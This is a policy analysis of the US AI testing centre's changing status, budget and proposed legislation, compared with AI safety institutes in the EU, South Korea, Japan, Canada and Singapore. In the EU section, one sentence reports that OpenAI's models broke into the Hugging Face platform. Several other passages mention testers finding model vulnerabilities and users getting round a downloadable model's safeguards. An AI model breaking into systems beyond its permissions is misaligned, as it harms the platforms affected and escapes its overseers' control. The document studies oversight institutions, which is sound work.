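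The halt was less complete than some later accounts suggest. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Testers found it potentially harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese models that anyone can download, but warned that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, nonetheless describes the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

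The centre later covered the next version, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. It has also published advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. A further draft, open for comment until February 2027, deals with "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

The administration most likely wanted mainly to keep results on American models private. Reports on Chinese models serve its policy of competing with China and don't embarrass American companies. Readers can therefore still learn from the centre how Chinese models perform, but it is harder to find its assessments of the American models that most people in the United States use.

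### Mythos and Fable

Also in June, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models: Claude Mythos 5, which was more closely held, and Claude Fable 5, its publicly accessible version. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Transformer describes the restrictions as export controls on both models.

The government's main experts on testing such models worked in the Commerce Department, which formally made the decision. Fall was briefed on the technical capabilities involved, and his staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on what followed. The outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David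 Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

The centre had a similarly small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Restricting an export is a political decision that a testing body should not expect to make, because ministers and officials also have to consider trade, diplomacy and the costs to a company. But they need to know what a model can do to judge its danger, and the government had funded a team to find that out. Transformer's account comes partly from unnamed sources, so it may understate advice the centre gave in private.

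The companies' own safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. In 2025, Anthropic had credited both governments' testers with finding a vulnerability. The American centre may now send its findings through classified channels, but it also has less than a third of the British institute's staff.

### Super intelligence

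That autumn the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By 30 September NIST had applied the new term to its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*.

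The centre's mission did not change with its name. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to Lutnick's list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still tests existing commercial systems, although the term "super intelligence" suggests more advanced ones.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The report did not name the three. Trump had just put the director of national intelligence,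 Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy, so the centre's leaders would be joining several officials already working on it.

In a vaguer account in November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. This may be a looser form of the October plan, or its first stage. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

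Critics fear that political appointees could now change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy for such powerful institutions. An informal arrangement adds to the concern because no public document states who can overrule the centre's scientists or approve their reports.

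Others think a centre with its leaders in the White House would have a better chance of being heard, because the president's staff made the important decisions on Mythos and Fable. It might also get more money. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said it needed to recruit talented people to work temporarily in government, although they could easily earn more in industry.

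The evidence so far favours the critics. While the centre was still formally under the Commerce Department, the White House removed a director and the administration stopped the reports. Its place in NIST had given it little protection, so the new reporting lines may mostly formalise control that the White House already had. The hoped-for benefits have not yet appeared, and the largest depends on how much money Congress gives the centre.

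Access could still be valuable. In September Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check that they do. The centre is one of the few parts of the government with the skills to check. If the White House wants the pact to work, it has good reason to listen to the centre's staff, and perhaps to let them publish their findings.

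### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the government spread the loan evenly over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The total for 2026 is therefore about $15 million.

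The different US budget figures also explain why comparisons with Britain vary. The Associated Press used $10 million and put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer used $15 million and wrote that the British institute had almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million. The two implied British budgets are therefore close.

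The lower American figure better reflects the funding the centre can rely on, because Congress had appropriated $10 million three years in a row, while the loan covered a period that ended on 30 September 2026.

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | Appropriation plus that year's half of the loan |
| $20 million a year | Authorised by the House bill for 2027–2032 |
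| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million a year | IFP's estimate of what the centre needs for all its tasks |
| $100 million a year | Amount sought by the House bill's sponsor |

IFP reached its estimate by listing the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and costing the staff, computers and contracts for each. The plan listed what agencies "should" do, but it did not legally oblige anyone to do it or pay for it. IFP also costed a smaller version, at $26 million a year, that could run basic tests but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The president's request is close to that amount. IFP wants the centre to have more money, so its larger figure is best read as the cost of an ambitious programme.

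The request also counts in the White House's favour. It includes $16 million for expansion, which would fund faster testing of new models, among other things, and the administration drew it up before Anthropic's first Mythos model made the subject urgent.

### The bills

The main proposal to write the centre into law is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Its main provisions would:

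- establish the centre within NIST under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation;
- authorise voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests;
- include its director in any process on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council;
- let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules, on salaries up to the vice-president's;
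- keep information from companies confidential unless they agree to its release, and stop any American government from using it to regulate the activity concerned;
- require an annual report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps;
- end the centre's legal basis after five years.

The bill would not let the centre demand a model or delay its release, and it expressly rules out any power to regulate. Its main benefit would be to stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre unilaterally. The bill amends the law under which Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in 2021. That committee appears to be inactive, which suggests that a statute does not ensure a body keeps working.

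The bill's guarantee of a place in White House discussions might have helped Fall during the 2026 dispute over Mythos and Fable. But the secretary would appoint the director, and the bill would not prevent another removal after four days. The bill says the director "may" publish evaluations. Leaving that choice to the centre's own head would be an improvement, but a director without protection from dismissal might be slow to defy the White House.

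#### The $20 million ceiling

The bill authorises $20 million a year for the centre, twice the 2026 appropriation but $7 million less than the president requested for 2027. Congress must appropriate the money separately, so the centre could receive less.

Few of those involved thought the figure was high enough. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 special appointments. Zoe Lofgren, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in his opening statement that funding should perhaps exceed what the amendments proposed, but he did not want to endanger the bill's later progress.

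According to Transformer, the obstacle was a House rule that prevents bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. The committee's members therefore chose a bill that could move forward rather than one with a realistic budget, and left the amount for later.

#### The larger draft

Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The centre would license private organisations to audit AI models and would supervise their work. The most advanced developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow its recommendations.

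This would make the centre almost a regulator, since it could withdraw a licence from an auditor that did poor work. The draft has not advanced as a whole because it would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats thought that part too broad. Obernolte and Trahan have tried to pass pieces of it separately.

Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, which has supercomputers and experience with national security. They argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote business and may not welcome bad news about a product. H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary decide whether to study a transfer, but only to another part of the Commerce Department.

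Neither proposal had become law by December 2026, and there is no sign that the full House had voted on H.R. 9363. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### What survived

The centre continued its technical work through a change of president and two name changes. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined under Biden, was still there in mid-2026, although other staff had left. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was carrying on with its testing and research as before.

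Companies have also kept working with the centre. On 28 October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the first such test from Scale's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Developers have their own reasons to cooperate, since the centre gives them a single, technically competent contact in Washington and cannot punish them for what it finds.

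| | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal home | NIST | NIST |
| Reporting line | Through NIST to the commerce secretary | Reportedly also to the White House, informally |
| Permanent head | Elizabeth Kelly | None |
| Testing agreements with leading developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Also Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| Reports on American models | Published jointly with the UK institute | Pause ordered in June 2026 |
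| Reports on Chinese models | None | Still appearing |
| Annual appropriation | $10 million | $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Basis in statute | None | None; bill approved in committee |

The losses are mainly in leadership, openness and a clear line of authority. They matter more to people outside the government than to a company that wants private advice on its safeguards. When the centre and its British counterpart reported jointly on new American models in 2024, anyone could compare their findings with the developers' claims. Since June 2026 outsiders have had to rely much more on the companies, the British institute and private testers.

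## What the earlier record implies for safety institutes

The EU and South Korea have given their AI safety institutes a basis in law, but this does more to keep an institute in existence than to ensure it can do its work. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand access to AI models and fine their developers, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when those powers took effect in August 2026. South Korea's institute has six technical evaluators and cannot make a company hand over a model. Japan's institute has no act of its own but has a much larger budget than South Korea's.

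### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office within its own staff in January 2024, by its own decision. The AI Act, adopted later that year, gives the Commission the sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Commission still organises its own departments, so it could rename the office or merge it with another, but some of its officials would still have to enforce the rules. No law established the British data ethics centre or its tasks, so it had no such protection.

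The EU AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The office can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), and tell a company to correct a problem (Article 93), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Companies do not need the office's approval before they release a model.

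The Act also provides for two groups of outside advisers. The scientific panel, whose experts must be independent of AI developers, can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to. The advisory forum gives opinions and must publish an annual report. It is the nearest successor to the High-Level Expert Group but, unlike that group, has no end date. But the Commission chooses most of the forum's members and all of the panel's, so it could weaken either by leaving seats empty, as may have happened to the National AI Advisory Committee in the United States.

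### South Korea's institute

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), which translates its name differently. Article 12 covers the institute. An amendment that month kept the article, as the list of contents from KLRI (2026), a Korean legal research institute, shows.

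ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) lists the legal tasks of South Korea's AI safety institute as analysing risks, developing safety tests and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The government left the rules on the institute's designation and operation to a decree, which it can change without a vote in parliament. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation* describes the draft decree. The institute is attached to ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, and has no separate budget or hiring powers.

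It has nevertheless done practical work. Kim Myung-joo, the director, told 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다*, that staff had evaluated models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models and had helped assess AI systems before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly used them. A model can give safer answers in one language than in another, so one that does well in English tests may still be unsafe for Korean users.

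### Japan, Canada and Singapore

Three other governments set up institutes in 2024 without passing a law to create them. Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada's institute belongs to ISED, the department that also runs the country's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence.

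| Body | Basis | Home | Can it demand a model? | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with tasks under the AI Act | European Commission | Yes | 36 staff in the evaluation unit |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | ETRI | No | 6 technical evaluators; 8.9 billion won in 2026 |
| Japan | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No | 31 staff, with 60 planned for 2026 |
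| Canada | Government decision | ISED | No | C$50 million over five years |
| Singapore | Government decision | Nanyang Technological University | No | No comparable figure |

A host organisation gives an institute offices, administrators and a payroll from the start. Denmark's Data Ethics Council and France's digital ethics committee have lasted with similar help. But the host has its own priorities, and a minister can move the work elsewhere without asking parliament.

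### The network drops "safety"

All five of these bodies and the British and American institutes belong to a ten-member international network founded in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a new focus that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

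The network's change of name partly followed those of the British and American institutes, which had already dropped "safety" from theirs. Its technical work continued. Members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide explains how to choose a test, how to get a model to perform at its best, and how to record the settings so that others can compare results. Like Singapore's AI Verify, it is an instrument that evaluators could keep using if one of the institutes closed, though it is too early to tell how many will use it.

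### Where the comparison with ethics bodies fails

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" in its founding statement, and this is the main difference between them and the ethics councils. A minister can replace a board of part-time experts with a list of people to consult, as happened in Britain, but a team that knows how to test whether a model can break into a computer network is much harder to replace because its methods and equipment take years to build.

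British advisory bodies have been more likely to close than executive ones. A testing institute has features of both, so it should be harder to close than a purely advisory body, although it also costs more to run.

Temporary bodies are also a poor model for safety institutes. The EU's expert group wrote seven requirements, disbanded in 2020 and still shaped a law in 2024. But a safety institute's work has no natural end, because a test result loses most of its value when the developer releases its next model.

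Institutes cannot simply take over from the councils either. A test can show how often a system makes mistakes about different groups of people, but someone still has to decide whether a welfare office should use it. Kim Myung-joo also pointed out that judging whether a model helps make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether it is addictive for teenagers. Kim wants specialist companies to do more of the testing and the institute to help them reach an international standard.

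### A law or a budget

The case for a statute is strongest where a new government may be hostile. Transformer argued that writing the American centre's role into law would help insulate it from political influence, and that the stability might attract better staff. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the publication that little may happen for a while, until a frightening incident creates sudden interest in strengthening the centre. If Bullock is right, a law passed then would still be in force after that interest faded.

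South Korea's safety institute shows the limits of this protection. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) published details of its resources that Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the National Assembly, had obtained. The institute had 8.9 billion won for 2026, compared with about 23.2 billion for its American counterpart, over 80 billion for Japan's and 121.6 billion for Britain's. It had five servers for running AI models, two of them rented. Lee's office doubted that this was enough to test the largest models properly.

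Lee wants a bigger institute, and the staff figures may cover different kinds of employee in each country. But Britain's budget is almost 14 times South Korea's, and differences in counting can't explain a gap that large.

South Korea's planned science ministry budget for 2027 includes 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, 36% more than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Spending on AI performance and infrastructure would more than double to 6.149 trillion won, 224 times the safety budget. One server purchase accounts for over half of that spending, but the ratio would still be about 84 to 1 without it.

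Lee proposes amending the AI Basic Act to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring. ETRI would no longer decide its staffing, but the government and parliament would still set the institute's funding. The US Office of Technology Assessment had similar protections and still closed when Congress stopped funding it.

IFP has identified ways to fund the American centre that do not depend entirely on Congress. NIST's leaders could move funds to it from a research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which they can spend flexibly. Other agencies could pay the centre for tests. Congress could also create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and charities could support fellowships and joint projects. IFP accepts that the centre's core work would still need public money, and it is right to, because an institute that relied on donations from AI companies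 would have a reason not to upset them.

The EU has a similar problem, although its law is much stronger. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short article on a Czech website, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the European Commission to raise the number of enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. The article predicts that officials will mostly act on complaints until the team grows.

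New York's task force had a legal basis but could do little without money and staff. So a government that already supports its institute would do better to secure several years' funding before seeking a statute. A statute is more urgent where the next minister may want to close the institute.

An institute also needs people outside government who would miss it if it closed, and most of the British advisory bodies abolished after 2010 lacked them. South Korea's institute is trying to build this support. It plans to open a website in early 2027 where people can report harm from AI, has worked with the science ministry to recruit 80 volunteers to look for problems, and has asked for a secure testing facility that Korean companies could share. These services could leave its six evaluators with even less time for each task, but they would give companies and the public a reason to defend its budget.

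### Voluntary or compulsory access

The main argument against compulsory testing, which British ministers have made, is that a developer may keep its newest models out of a country whose rules it dislikes. Voluntary testing can also work. Developers have fixed flaws in their models after British tests.

It works less well for a country with little influence over developers. OpenAI signed a cooperation agreement with South Korea's institute in June 2026 (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). Five months later, Kim Myung-joo said access to unreleased models was still an unsolved problem. Kim said companies do not invite evaluators in just because the institute wants to test something, and that the institute has to win access through diplomacy and rules. Kim did not ask for the power to stop a release. Kim thought the institute should supply the evidence, and companies and the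 government should decide what to do with it.

An institute that depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. There is no public example of an institute softening a report for this reason, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if one did.

New York's task force shows the risk of relying on cooperation, since it struggled to get information even from its own city's agencies. AI companies have more reason to refuse because they have trade secrets to protect from competitors.

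The EU has only begun to test the alternative. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the Hugging Face platform that July. The break-in happened before the enforcement powers began, so it is weak evidence of how well they work. But by October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

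Compulsion can also limit what testers receive, because a company facing a possible fine may let its lawyers decide what to send and provide only what the law requires. British testers, working by agreement, have sometimes received more than that. The most promising arrangement is probably routine voluntary testing, with a legal power in reserve for a company that refuses. That power would also make refusals less likely.

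### Near the head of government or apart

Transformer's comparison of the British and American institutes supports keeping safety institutes close to the centre of government. Both had skilled staff, but the British institute had better links with the prime minister's office and the security agencies, and seemed to have more influence across government.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a design that relies less on any one agency. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on a president's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They expect neutral technical oversight by government agencies to erode as a result.

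One proposal is a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. At present a company can choose who tests its model, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the next contract. The clearinghouse would choose the auditor instead, and participating companies would pay fees into a common system. The weakness is that the fees are optional, so a developer that expects a bad result could stay out unless customers or insurers insisted on an audit.

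The record of the ethics bodies gives some support to each side. The British centre had more effect from inside government but lost its independence, while the Danish council is still free to criticise but is often ignored.

But an institute can be far from the prime minister's office and still lack independence. South Korea's institute is well away from the president's office, but its budget passes through ETRI. Moving the American centre out of the Commerce Department, as some lawmakers have discussed, would not guarantee its independence either. The departments of Energy, State and War would each bring useful expertise, but each would also have its own reasons to prefer some findings over others.

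A government can provide for access to leaders and scientific independence separately. The head of an institute could have guaranteed meetings with the president or prime minister, while the scientists worked for an organisation whose leaders decided when to publish. The House bill on the American centre partly does this, but the director could still be dismissed.

### Existence or publication

The American centre has survived, but since June 2026 outsiders have learned little from it about new American models. Guaranteeing the centre's existence would not have prevented that. ITIF, which is generally critical of heavy regulation, wants South Korea to amend Article 12 so that its institute tests AI systems already in use, monitors failures and publishes what it finds. It argues that oversight should depend on how systems perform rather than on how much computing power was used to train them.

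The objections to a duty to publish are serious. A report on how a model's safeguards failed could help an attacker, and a company might withdraw from voluntary testing if it expected embarrassment. In a paper for the international network, Canada's institute addresses the security risk by suggesting that evaluators share as much as possible, including the purpose and method of each test, but withhold details such as data on biological weapons or cyberattacks and the prompts that defeated a safeguard. Withholding these details would not reassure a company that is mainly worried about its reputation.

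Publication alone also does not make anyone act. Denmark's council published its own assessment of the police intelligence bill but could not require an answer. The British Climate Change Committee is in a better position because the government must reply to its annual report by a set date. Governments can still miss legal deadlines. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had reported the contact points for AI supervision that were due the previous August.

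In its paper for the network, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to decide first which decision a test will inform, who will make that decision, and which results would change it. An institute that followed this advice could name the responsible minister or company in its report, so readers would know whom to ask for a reply.

If a government already wants to keep its safety institute, requiring the institute to publish would probably add more than guaranteeing its existence. The requirement could be quite modest. Within a fixed time after a major model's release, the institute would state whether it had tested the model, how much access and time it had, and whether the developer had fixed any serious problems. These statements would reveal little to an attacker, and they would put a company's refusal to cooperate on record without relying on a journalist to discover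 it.
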